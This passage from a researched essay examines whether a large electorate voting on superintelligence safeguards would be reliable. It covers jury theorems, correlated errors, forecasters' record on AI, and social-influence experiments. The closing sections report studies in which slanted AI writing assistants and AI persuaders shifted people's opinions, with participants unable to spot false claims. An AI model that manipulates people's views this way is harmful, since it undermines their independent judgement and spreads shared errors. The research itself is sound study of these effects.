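Nineteen tasks are enough to distinguish a voter with competence 0.35 from one with 0.75, but far too few to reliably distinguish 0.49 from 0.51. A voter at 0.49 would pass the test 47 per cent of the time and a voter at 0.51 would pass 53 per cent of the time, so the filter would barely improve an electorate whose members are all close to chance. There is also no set of practice tasks for a vote on superintelligence. Voters who got feedback on other questions would have to assume that their skill carries over, and voters without feedback would have to rely on how sure they feel. If confident people are right no more often than hesitant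 ones, abstention by the hesitant would make the electorate smaller but no more competent.

### How well people forecast AI

Nobody has measured voters' competence on questions about superintelligence. The closest evidence comes from forecasting, where the probabilities people give can be checked against what happens. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock became puzzled in the 1980s that respected analysts disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going. Tetlock collected testable forecasts from experts and found, Harford reports, that they were no more accurate than a chimpanzee throwing darts. This is a reason not to assume that any panel of experts has a competence of 0.8. Tetlock later found that a small number of people forecast unusually well, and called them superforecasters.

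Ordinary people beat chance at forecasting, at least on general news events. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench test asks questions such as whether Ukraine will hold a presidential election before a ceasefire. Always giving even odds scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. Harford reports that superforecasters scored 68.9 and ordinary people 62.8. The institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reports that in 2024 the public's median forecast ranked second, just behind the superforecasters and ahead of every AI model. But Good Judgment, a firm that sells superforecasters' predictions, notes in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that most of the questions settled so far have short time horizons. A vote on superintelligence would concern effects over decades or longer.

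AI itself has been harder to predict. In a 2022 tournament, 169 superforecasters and subject experts answered 172 questions about threats to humanity, and 38 of the questions had resolved by 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups badly underestimated AI. On three standard tests of AI systems, superforecasters had put the chance of the results AI achieved at 9, 7 and 20 per cent, and experts had put it at 21, 25 and 44 per cent. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had thought 2.3 per cent likely and experts 8.6 per cent.

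All of these probabilities were below one half. If each group had voted yes or no on the four results, a typical member would have been wrong every time, and a larger panel of similar people would have been wrong more reliably. A 20 per cent forecast isn't mistaken just because the event happens, but four surprises in the same direction suggest a shared bias, even though the questions are closely related and count for less than four separate tests. The bias wasn't general pessimism about technology, since both groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air.

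The tournament still offers some support for pooling judgements, because the median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. It offers less support for relying on the public, because a comparison group of educated laypeople performed about as well as the bottom 3 per cent of participants. Most individual forecasters, including experts, did worse than a rule that predicted no change.

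One result from the tournament is a problem for every scheme that selects or favours competent people. Participants who were more accurate on the questions settled so far held much the same views about long-term risks as less accurate participants, with all the correlations close to zero. Giving accurate forecasters more weight would therefore barely have changed the group's estimate of the danger from AI by 2100.

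### The 2025 and 2026 surveys

The institute now surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14 per cent of the problems on a hard programming test in 2026, and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that a new model reached 33 per cent shortly after the survey closed. The model solved five of only 15 problems, so the exact figure means little, but the experts' forecast was too low, as in the 2022 tournament.

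The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (April and May 2026) asked how long a task AI can complete, measured by the time it takes a skilled person. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (May and June 2026) asked about harm. The table gives median forecasts, except in the last row, which gives the share of each group.

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
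|---|---|---|---|
| Longest software task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which AI first completes eight-hour tasks 80 per cent of the time | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |
| Chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | 62% | 70% | 35% |
| Expect AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |

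So far, only the forecasts in the first row can be partly checked. On 8 May 2026, while the survey was still open, the research organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. That already exceeded the public's forecast for the whole year and nearly matched those of the other two groups. All three groups seem to have forecast too low again, the public by the most. The groups fall in the same order on eight-hour tasks, which the public expects seven years later than the experts do.

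The other rows suggest that the public expects AI to matter less than experts do, rather than simply fearing it more. The public was less likely to expect benefits from AI, but it also gave a much lower probability of a major disaster. The institute also asked panellists to rate AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that compares it with past inventions. The public's average was 7.25, against 8.06 for the experts and 7.89 for the superforecasters. Over the previous nine months, the experts had raised their ratings by 0.20 points, the superforecasters by 0.39 and the public by only 0.07.

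This pattern matters for a vote on superintelligence because the typical expert would say a major AI disaster by 2050 is more likely than not, while the typical member of the public would disagree. Nobody yet knows who is right, and the experts' record on AI gives no reason to treat their answer as settled. But if the public is wrong, its error is the kind of shared lean that Caplan described, which the miracle of aggregation cannot remove. If both groups err in the same direction, as they have on the speed of AI progress, adding experts to the electorate would reduce the error but not eliminate it.

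Expert estimates also depend heavily on assumptions about how fast AI advances. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10 per cent of the world's people by 2100 at 2 per cent if progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10 per cent if it is rapid. Someone who underestimates the speed of AI will therefore tend to underestimate its danger too. It also matters exactly which question the experts answered. According to *explaining a subtle but important error in the leap survey*, an earlier report presented a statistic as the probability of rapid AI progress, although the panel had predicted what share of its members would choose the word "rapid" in 2030.

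### What the public wants

Polls about superintelligence mostly ask what people want done about it. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in autumn 2025. Sixty-four per cent wanted developers either to wait until superhuman AI is proven safe and controllable or never to build it, and 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation.

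These answers are important evidence about consent and the kind of risk people will bear, but very weak evidence about competence. As with Goodin's 60–40 vote, the size of the majority doesn't show whether it is right. People might want to wait for reasons that have little to do with the likelihood of disaster, such as distrust of AI companies or fear of losing their jobs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, the public thought a major AI disaster less likely than the experts did, so widespread caution doesn't necessarily come from a high estimate of the danger.

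The poll also doesn't test whether respondents can judge evidence of safety, which is harder than agreeing that developers should wait until a system is proven safe. An electorate that controlled a superintelligence would have to decide whether particular evidence amounts to proof, and people who agree on waiting can disagree completely about that. The poll cannot distinguish a good judge of that evidence from someone who would vote to wait whatever it showed.

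## Why correlated errors limit the gains from large numbers

Condorcet's theorem and the arithmetic of averaging both rely on unrelated mistakes cancelling out, but real voters' mistakes are related even when the voters never meet. How much a larger group helps depends on how strongly the mistakes are related and whether that relationship weakens as the group grows.

### Why secret ballots do not make votes independent

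A secret ballot prevents one person's vote from influencing another's, but the same thing can still influence both. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) imagine a government asking a panel of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists cannot communicate, but they all read the same published figures. If those figures make the banks look healthier than they are, most of the panel will miss the coming crash. The economists may also interpret the figures with the same mistaken theory, and the weather can affect all their answers if it gives them headaches.

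Such influences are common causes. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach proposed that if two things tend to occur together and neither influences the other, they have a common cause, and the link between them disappears once we hold that cause fixed. For the two colleagues who take the same train, the cause is the train. Once we know it was half an hour late, we learn nothing more about whether one colleague was late from the fact that the other was.

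Many common causes would affect how people vote on a safeguard for a superintelligence. The voters might all rely on one safety report, think about AI with concepts they learned from the same few sources, and vote in the week after an alarming accident. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, common causes usually make errors cluster. If one voter is wrong, the shared evidence is more likely to have been misleading, so the other voters are more likely to be wrong too.

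### What correlation does to an average

Suppose n people each estimate a quantity, each estimate has variance s², and every pair of estimates has the same correlation, r. The correlation is the covariance divided by s², and the covariance is the average product of the two estimates' deviations from their expected values. So r is positive if the two estimates tend to be above or below their expected values together, 0 if they have no such tendency, and 1 if their deviations are always identical.

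The variance of the sum of the estimates is the total of the covariances over all n² ordered pairs, including each person paired with themselves. The n self-pairs contribute s² each, and the n(n − 1) pairs of different people contribute r × s² each. Taking the mean divides this total by n², so

variance of the mean = (n × s² + n(n − 1) × r × s²) / n² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

If r is zero, this is s²/n, the variance for independent people. If r is positive, the term (1 − r)/n shrinks as people join, but the term r stays the same.

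The effective number of voters is the number of independent people whose mean would have the same variance. Setting s² divided by that number equal to the expression above gives

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

which approaches 1/r as the group grows.

| People | r = 0.01 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
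| 1,000,000 | 100 | 10 | 2.0 |

At a correlation of 0.1, ten people count as about five independent people, a hundred as about nine, and a million as ten. The formula also leaves out any error that everyone makes to the same degree every time, because such an error adds nothing to the variance.

### Panels and electorates

As a group grows from one person to n, the variance of its mean falls by s² × (1 − r) × (1 − 1/n), and it can never fall by more than s² × (1 − r). Correlation makes this possible reduction smaller, but n people still achieve the same share of it, 1 − 1/n, as they would if they were independent.

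Most of the benefit of averaging therefore comes from moving from one controller to a few dozen. If each person's error has a variance of 1 and any two people's errors have a correlation of 0.1, the mean error of 30 people has a variance of 0.13 and that of a million people has a variance of 0.10. The averaging argument supports a small panel chosen at random almost as strongly as a whole electorate. An electorate might still be preferable for other reasons, such as being harder to bribe.

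The panel must be random, though, because the correlation depends on who is in it. Suppose the errors of two people from the same country have a correlation of 0.3, and those of two people from different countries have a correlation of 0.05. A hundred people from one country then count as 3.3 independent people, and so do a hundred million, while a hundred people from a hundred different countries count as 17. Finding members whose errors are less alike can therefore help more than any increase in numbers. The same arithmetic applies to the dampening claim, with people's wishes in place of their estimates.

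### Dietrich's conflict between independence and competence

*The Premises of Condorcet's Jury Theorem Are Not Simultaneously Justified* (Dietrich 2008) describes as tempting but sloppy a type of argument for applying Condorcet's theorem to voters who face one particular question with one particular body of evidence. The argument relies on votes being independent once their common causes are held fixed. One example is a panel of judges who must convict or acquit. According to the argument, the judges are competent because each is right more than half the time over many criminal cases, and their votes are independent because, within a single case, nothing else links them once the shared evidence and discussion are held fixed.

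It is reasonable to assume that judges are competent on a case picked at random from many, and that their votes are independent on one fixed case, but the argument needs both to hold for the same case. Suppose an innocent defendant confesses to protect the real murderer. Given the confession, the judges' votes are independent, but each judge may have only a 10 per cent chance of being right. Adding judges then makes the wrong verdict more likely.

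| What we hold fixed | Are the votes independent? | Are the voters competent? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No, because shared evidence is good in some cases and misleading in others | Plausibly, over all cases |
| Only whether the defendant is guilty | No, for the same reason | Plausibly, for the guilty and for the innocent |
| Everything that influences more than one voter | Yes | Not in cases where the evidence is misleading |

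What remains random in the last row is whatever affects a single voter, such as a bad night's sleep or a lapse of attention.

Dietrich objects that nobody can tell when voters are incompetent on a fixed question, though he doesn't claim they usually are. The size of the majority doesn't reveal their incompetence, as with Goodin's 60–40 vote. To tell whether the evidence in this case is misleading, an observer would already have to know whether the defendant is guilty, and would then not need the vote.

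Voters who are right on most questions can still form an unreliable majority, even if their votes are independent on each question. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, half of all questions are easy, and each voter is right on them 99 per cent of the time. The other half are difficult, and each voter is right on them 49 per cent of the time. A single voter is right on 74 per cent of all questions. A majority of 1,001 people is right on nearly all the easy questions but only 26 per cent of the difficult ones, or about 63 per cent overall. As the electorate grows further, the majority's overall accuracy falls towards 50 per cent.

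### The Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem

Dietrich and Spiekermann proved a theorem that accepts this conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem. It has two conditions:

- Once we hold the common causes fixed, each voter's being right is independent of the others'.
- Every voter has the same competence on a given question, but competence varies between questions. For any distance e, a competence of ½ + e is at least as common as a competence of ½ − e. So 0.6 must be at least as common as 0.4, and 0.51 at least as common as 0.49.

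Under these conditions, adding voters (two at a time, to avoid ties) never makes the majority less reliable and usually makes it more reliable. As the electorate grows, the majority's reliability approaches the probability that voters are competent on the question, plus half the probability that they do no better than chance on it. However large the group, its reliability cannot exceed the probability that the shared evidence is not misleading.

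To see why larger groups do better, take questions on which competence is ½ + e, which make up a share a of the total, and questions on which it is ½ − e, which make up a share b. Let P be the majority's reliability on the first type. Its reliability on the second type is then 1 − P, because those voters are wrong exactly as often as the others are right. Together, the two types contribute

a × P + b × (1 − P) = b + (a − b) × P

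By Condorcet's theorem P rises with the number of voters, so the total rises whenever a is greater than b.

Suppose voters' competence is 0.6 on 80 per cent of questions and 0.4 on the other 20 per cent, where the evidence is misleading, so that their average competence is 0.56. The table compares this electorate with one whose voters are independent and have competence 0.56 on every question.

| Number of voters | Misleading evidence on 20% of questions | Independent voters at 0.56 |
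|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 56% |
| 11 | 65% | 66% |
| 101 | 79% | 89% |
| 1,001 | 80% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 80% | almost 100% |

The two electorates are about equally accurate with 11 voters. Beyond about a hundred voters, the second keeps improving while the first barely changes. A million voters in the first will split about 60 to 40 on every question, and the majority will be right four times in five, a rate that another hundred million votes would not improve.

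The correlation that causes this limit is tiny. Since votes are independent on any given question, the covariance of two votes is the variance of competence between questions, which is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2² = 0.0064. Dividing by 0.56 × 0.44, the variance of a single vote, gives a correlation of 0.026. Learning that one voter is right raises the probability that another is right from 56 per cent to only 57. A survey could easily miss such a weak correlation, yet it leaves a huge electorate wrong on one question in five.

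The effective number doesn't reliably indicate how often a majority is right. With a correlation of 0.026, a huge electorate counts as about 39 independent voters, who at a competence of 0.56 would be right about 77 per cent of the time, close to the electorate's 80. But in the example with competences of 0.99 and 0.49, the correlation is 0.32 and the effective number is three. Three independent voters with the same average competence, 0.74, would be right 83 per cent of the time, while the electorate in the example ends up at 50. The formula describes the spread of the vote share, but a majority's accuracy also depends on how often that share falls below one half. Kaniovski (2008) found a family of distributions in which correlation has no effect on a jury's reliability, and another model in which enlarging a jury with positive correlation can lower its reliability up to a certain size and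 then raise it.

The second condition of the Competence-Sensitive Jury Theorem can also fail when voters are more likely to be right than wrong on most questions. Suppose their competence rises to 0.9 on the easy 80 per cent of questions and stays at 0.4 on the rest. The condition fails because there are no questions with a competence of 0.6 to balance those at 0.4. A group of five is then right 86 per cent of the time, but a group of a million is right only 80 per cent of the time. Real questions could well be like this, with many obvious ones and some that are slightly misleading, and the best group would then be small.

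In Condorcet's version of the theorem, a large enough electorate is almost infallible even if its members are only slightly better than chance, so education seems unnecessary, and discussion seems dangerous because it makes voters less independent. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's version, a discussion is one more common cause to hold fixed, and it helps if it turns difficult questions into easy ones. If publishing the raw results of safety tests did this for half the difficult questions in the example, the limit would rise from 80 to 90 per cent, which no number of extra voters could achieve. A discussion that spread a misleading claim would lower the limit by turning easy questions into difficult ones.

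### Ladha and Pivato on crowds that still converge

Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, summarises the results that Krishna Ladha published in the 1990s. In 1992 Ladha showed that Condorcet's conclusion, that a very large group is almost certain to be right, still holds for correlated voters if the average covariance between them is small enough.

Ladha's 1993 theorem covers interchangeable voters, meaning that swapping any of them leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved that an unlimited supply of such voters behaves as if one level of competence were drawn at random for everyone before each question and they then voted independently. The example with competences of 0.6 and 0.4 has this structure. Ladha concluded that, for certain distributions of competence, a majority is more reliable than a single voter. Dietrich and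 Spiekermann corrected this to "at least as reliable", because a majority cannot improve on voters who are always right.

In 1995 Ladha modelled opinions spreading from voter to voter as draws from an urn. Each voter draws a ball, votes for the answer it represents, and returns it with another ball of the same colour, so each vote makes the next voter more likely to agree. If the urn starts with three white balls, for the correct answer, and two black balls, for the wrong one, the first voter is right 60 per cent of the time and a majority of three is right 63 per cent of the time. As the group grows, its reliability rises towards a limit of about 69 per cent. In this model, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's, a large group is more reliable than a single voter but can still be wrong.

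Pivato's theorem gives general conditions under which the crowd does become almost certain to be right. For a yes-or-no vote, they amount to two:

- Each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, by some fixed margin.
- The average covariance between pairs of voters shrinks to zero as the group grows.

The reasoning extends the formula for a group with equal correlations to any group, where the variance of the mean is the average variance divided by n, plus (n − 1)/n times the average covariance. If both parts approach zero as n grows, the share of correct votes approaches its expected value, which is above one half. Pivato also extends the result to votes with several options and to estimates of quantities.

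Average covariance can approach zero as a population grows, even if people are strongly correlated with those close to them. Suppose a population consists of communities of 200, with a correlation of 0.5 within each community and zero between communities. A thousand people then count as about ten independent voters, but a million count as almost 10,000. If the correlation were instead 0.1 between all pairs, a million people would count as only about ten. The number keeps growing in the first case because each new community adds errors unrelated to those of the others.

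Pivato proves similar results for social networks in which only people with a direct link have correlated errors. The results hold if the average number of links per person grows more slowly than the population. Some people can have enormous numbers of contacts, provided such people are rare enough. The condition fails if every pair of people has the same fixed chance of a link, however small, because the average number of links then grows in proportion to the population. Pivato considers that unrealistic for friendships, but a newspaper or broadcast that reaches a fixed share of the population has the same effect. Later evidence on media, peers and AI advice bears on how strong such links are.

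People with opposite errors help a group, and Pivato sees this as an argument for a free press, adversarial trials and rival political parties. But a variance can't be negative, so the average correlation between errors in a group of n can't be lower than −1/(n − 1), which is practically zero for a million voters. Rival parties can offset the correlation within each party, but they can't make the average correlation of a large electorate noticeably negative.

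Pivato's theorem greatly weakens the independence premise, but it still faces Dietrich's conflict. Suppose a safety report that everyone reads may be misleading. Across many such reports, the covariance between any two readers' judgments is the same whether there are a thousand readers or a billion, so the second condition fails. If we hold one misleading report fixed, the covariance disappears, but the readers are more likely to be wrong than right, so the first condition fails.

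### A question that nobody has faced before

For average covariance to vanish, new voters must keep bringing evidence or judgements that are unrelated to most of what the group already has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case that might qualify, in which each doctor runs a separate test for a virus on the same patient, so more doctors provide more evidence. Even so, the tests are not fully independent, because something about the patient's body could make all of them fail. Political questions are further from this ideal, since voters mostly interpret a limited stock of existing facts.

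The question of whether an unprecedented superintelligence is safe to deploy would be an extreme case. Voters would have no experience of their own, and almost everything they knew would come from a few teams that had tested the system. Pivato cites a 2004 result by Dietrich and List that an electorate in this position can't be more reliable than its sources. Suppose five teams investigate independently and each reaches the right conclusion 80 per cent of the time. A majority of the teams is then right 94 per cent of the time, and so is an electorate that always follows that majority, whether it has a thousand members or a billion. Two more such teams would raise the figure to 97 per cent.

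The teams may also share causes of error. If all their tests last a month, none can reveal a fault that appears only after a year. Such gaps are more likely because nobody has yet seen how systems of this kind fail. The evidence might also be too thin to settle the matter, however well people interpret it.

Voters from different countries and professions might be suspicious of different things and so interpret the same report differently. That would lower the correlation, but the average covariance would still settle above zero unless the differences kept multiplying as the electorate grew. The forecasters who underestimated AI in the 2022 tournament came from varied fields and still erred in the same direction. Nobody could measure the covariance or the voters' competence in advance, because there is no record of similar votes.

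Voters' errors are more likely to be independent on the parts of a decision that they know from their own lives. Nurses in one town and farmers in another can judge separately how a rule for AI would change their work, and each additional town adds information that the others lack. A large electorate could therefore learn much more than a panel of thirty about how a proposed rule would affect people, but little more about whether the AI system would obey it.

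## Shared media, social influence and AI advice

Most voters form their view of a public question partly from a newspaper, a broadcaster or somebody they trust. Pivato's theorem allows for errors that friends share, but it fails when one source reaches a fixed fraction of the population. A simple model shows how much a few such sources limit an electorate's accuracy.

### Copying an outlet

Suppose k news outlets each publish a recommendation on whether a safeguard for a superintelligence is adequate. Each outlet is right with probability 0.6, independently of the others. Every voter picks one outlet at random and votes as it recommends. In a large electorate the outlets' audiences are almost equal, so most voters are right exactly when most outlets are right. Condorcet's formula then gives the probability that the majority is right, with k in place of the number of voters.

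| Outlets | Chance that the majority of voters is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 64.8% |
| 5 | 68.3% |
| 11 | 75.3% |
| 101 | 97.9% |

If a hundred million voters each copy one of three outlets with equal audiences, their majority is no more reliable than a jury of three. If one outlet reaches more than half the voters, the majority always follows it and is right only as often as that outlet, 60 per cent of the time, however many smaller outlets there are. Outlets that all reprint the same news agency count as one.

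### Following a leader

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 1989 model by Boland, Proschan and Tong in which each voter copies an opinion leader with some probability. Suppose those who don't copy judge for themselves, and everyone, including the leader, has a competence of 0.6. If the leader is wrong and a share c of the voters copies the leader, correct votes make up 0.6 × (1 − c) of the total. This is a majority only if c is below one sixth.

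This produces a sharp threshold. If 10 per cent of voters copy the leader, 54 per cent still vote correctly when the leader is wrong, and a large electorate is almost always right. If 20 per cent copy the leader, only 48 per cent vote correctly when the leader is wrong, and the electorate is right 60 per cent of the time. When voters' own competence is 0.51, the correct share falls below half when the leader is wrong even if only 2 per cent copy the leader.

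Rival leaders make an electorate much more accurate as long as most people think for themselves. Suppose 30 per cent of voters are followers. If they all follow one leader, the electorate is right 60 per cent of the time. If they divide equally among three independent leaders and only one is right, the correct side still wins, with 10 per cent of the vote from followers and 42 per cent from everyone else. The electorate fails only when all three leaders are wrong, so it is right 93.6 per cent of the time. By contrast, when everyone copied an outlet, going from one outlet to three added less than five percentage points to the electorate's accuracy.

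David Estlund argued in 1994 that, under certain conditions, deferring to opinion leaders can make voters more competent without destroying their independence. For example, a leader might be right 80 per cent of the time and give reasons for each recommendation. Voters who would be right 60 per cent of the time alone might judge these reasons well enough to accept 70 per cent of the good recommendations and reject 70 per cent of the bad ones. Each voter would then be right 70 per cent of the time whether or not the leader was, so knowing that the leader erred would give no information about whether the followers did.

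The condition is demanding, because voters must be as good at catching the leader's mistakes as they are at recognising sound advice. Suppose they accept 90 per cent of the good recommendations but reject only 30 per cent of the bad ones. Each voter is then right 78 per cent of the time, compared with 70 per cent in Estlund's favourable case, but a large electorate of such voters is wrong whenever the leader is. Deference can therefore make the majority less accurate even when it makes each voter more accurate.

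### Seeing other people's estimates

People also influence one another without any leader. *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment on this with 144 students in Zurich, in groups of 12. Each student gave five estimates for each of six factual questions, such as how many murders the Swiss authorities registered in 2006. Between rounds, the students saw nobody else's answers for some questions, the group's average for others, and every member's estimates for the rest. Each sat alone in a cubicle and earned money only for accuracy, so nobody gained by agreeing with the others.

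When students saw other people's answers, their estimates converged, but the group's collective error hardly changed. The truth also ended up closer to the edge of the group's range of answers, and the students became more confident. An official who consulted such a group would find similar, confident answers that might not include the right one.

Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the diversity of the students' answers but left the error of their mean about the same. By the diversity prediction theorem, the average student must therefore have moved closer to the truth. But the group also lost the wide spread of answers that would have given an observer reason to be careful.

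Lorenz and colleagues used the logarithms of the guesses in these calculations because a few huge guesses distorted the ordinary mean. When participants estimated Switzerland's population density, which is 184 inhabitants per square kilometre, the median guess was 130 and the mean was 2,644. They also deleted several answers from participants who had typed absurdly large numbers for fun, in some cases to see how far the group's average would jump.

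Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017), in *Network dynamics of social influence in the wisdom of crowds*, reached a more hopeful conclusion. They randomly assigned people to networks or to a control group whose members revised their estimates alone. In decentralised networks, where everyone saw the estimates of the same number of others, the group's average became more accurate after people revised, even though their estimates grew more alike. In centralised networks, where one person's estimates reached far more people than anyone else's, the average was as likely to worsen as to improve, depending on whether the central person was accurate.

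Exchanging estimates can improve a group's average even though nobody gains any new facts. If everyone moves the same fraction of the way towards the mean, the mean doesn't change. But people who know more tend to move less, so the mean shifts towards their estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 100, 130 and 160, with a mean of 130. If the first person holds firm and the third moves halfway to the mean, the mean falls to 125. If instead the third holds firm and the first moves halfway, the mean rises to 135. The group therefore gains only when the more confident people also know more. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* suggests using this tendency by taking account of how much each person resists the group.

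Becker, Porter and Centola extended the work to politics in 2019. In two web experiments, Democrats and Republicans answered factual questions on which the parties tend to disagree, then saw estimates only from members of their own party. Their answers became more accurate, and the gap between the parties narrowed. So at least for questions of fact, contact with like-minded people did not reinforce their shared errors.

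### Why the experiments disagree

These results differ partly because Lorenz and colleagues had only 24 groups in each condition, too few to detect a modest gain reliably. They did observe a slight fall in collective error.

The type of question also matters. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants. They treat a group's answer after interaction as

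ω × (the most influential member's first estimate) + (1 − ω) × (the mean of all first estimates)

where ω runs from 0, when everyone counts equally, to 1, when one person decides. When first estimates fell in a roughly symmetrical bell shape, groups did better with decentralised influence. When a few people had guessed enormous numbers, groups did better if some members had more influence than others. A random influential member is unlikely to be one of the wild guessers, so the extra weight pulls the answer back towards the majority's guesses.

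This argument for leaders is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the truth is 100, nine people guess 100 and one guesses 1,100. The mean is 200. A member picked at random to decide alone is exactly right nine times in ten and wrong by 1,000 the other time. Almaatouq and colleagues count how often each method comes closer to the truth, and by that standard the random member does much better. But the random member's average squared error is 100,000, compared with 10,000 for the mean. In their model, unequal weights raise the expected squared error whenever the estimates have a finite variance, because they increase the variance of the group's answer without changing its expected value. For an irreversible decision, the rare large error may matter more than the frequent small gain. The median in this example is 100, which is exactly right.

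People can also make the same error without communicating. In a 2011 study by Joseph Simmons and colleagues, American football fans bet more than $20,000 over a season on whether the stronger team would win by more than a set number of points. The researchers set this number too high, so the stronger team usually failed to win by that much, yet the crowd kept betting on it, even when the fans knew the number had been inflated. The bias grew over the season. If these fans had seen one another's bets, their agreement would have looked like evidence that they were right. But when the researchers asked for the expected point difference instead, the crowd's predictions were unbiased.

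How people interact probably matters too. *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds* (Becker, 2018) distinguishes conforming to avoid disapproval from treating other people's opinions as evidence. In a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard, people conformed much less when they were anonymous. Discussion can also let people share their arguments as well as their estimates. Gustafson and colleagues found in 1973 that talking improved small groups' estimates while written feedback did not, although later studies found that written feedback also helps.

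Nearly all of these experiments concern numerical estimates. Becker noted that researchers had barely studied how influence affects yes-or-no beliefs, the kind a referendum counts.

### AI models as outlets

Hundreds of millions of people now talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics. A few companies supply most of these systems, so the outlet model roughly describes voters who take their advice, with a k of perhaps three to five. However, the errors of different AI systems are correlated, which violates the outlet model's assumption of independent errors.

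Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 language models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set of questions, mostly with ten options, pairs drawn from 349 models agreed on 42 per cent of their shared errors, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and people might choose the same ones. But if most voters follow models that agree on a wrong answer, the majority will be wrong whatever the reason for the agreement.

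More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. As models improve, asking a second one for advice could therefore become less useful.

In the earlier example, 30 per cent of voters divide their loyalty among three advisers who are each right 60 per cent of the time. When the advisers err independently, the electorate is right 93.6 per cent of the time. If they always give the same answer on half of all questions and err independently on the rest, all three are wrong 23.2 per cent of the time, and the electorate is right 76.8 per cent of the time.

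In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, which Spiro contrasts with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Spiro calls the three models a single oracle with noise. By the earlier formula, three forecasters with this correlation count as about 1.2 independent ones.

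That comparison is probably too harsh. Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0, so every forecaster's error includes the same outcome. Two forecasters who always answer 50 per cent would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. The 0.77 therefore reflects both shared mistakes and events nobody could have foreseen. The models are also older, and some may have seen the answers during training, though the result barely changed when Spiro removed the questions where that seemed likely.

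He then looked for signs that the models' mistakes had spread to people, using 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The community's forecasts moved in the direction the models would have pulled them, but they were also moving towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that he found no significant effect of AI. The test had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated. Metaculus users also forecast much better than any of the three models, so they had little reason to follow them, though ordinary voters may have more.

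There is better evidence that AI help affects what people write. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, readers gave higher ratings to stories whose writers had received ideas from a language model, but those stories resembled one another more than stories by people who worked alone. In a 2023 study, Maurice Jakesch and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society, and gave some of them a writing assistant set to favour one side. Those people wrote more in favour of that side and also leaned towards it in a survey afterwards. An assistant with the same slight lean for everyone would produce a shared error, which adding more people cannot remove.

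### How persuasive AI has become

People who run AI systems can also use them to change minds deliberately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, with 18,978 conversations in all. In three of them, British participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

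AI systems moved opinions about 13 points further than a neutral chat did, compared with 4.7 points for randomly chosen members of the public, 6.9 for professional canvassers and 8.3 for elite competitive debaters. After the debaters practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, their effect rose only to 9.7 points, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average gift by about 21p and canvassers by about 7p.

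AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. Across conditions, the number of checkable claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims.

Participants also could not tell which persuaders were misleading them. The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether people thought their partner had made things up, with a correlation of 0.05. Estlund's defence of opinion leaders requires voters to accept good advice more readily than bad, which people in these conversations mostly didn't do.

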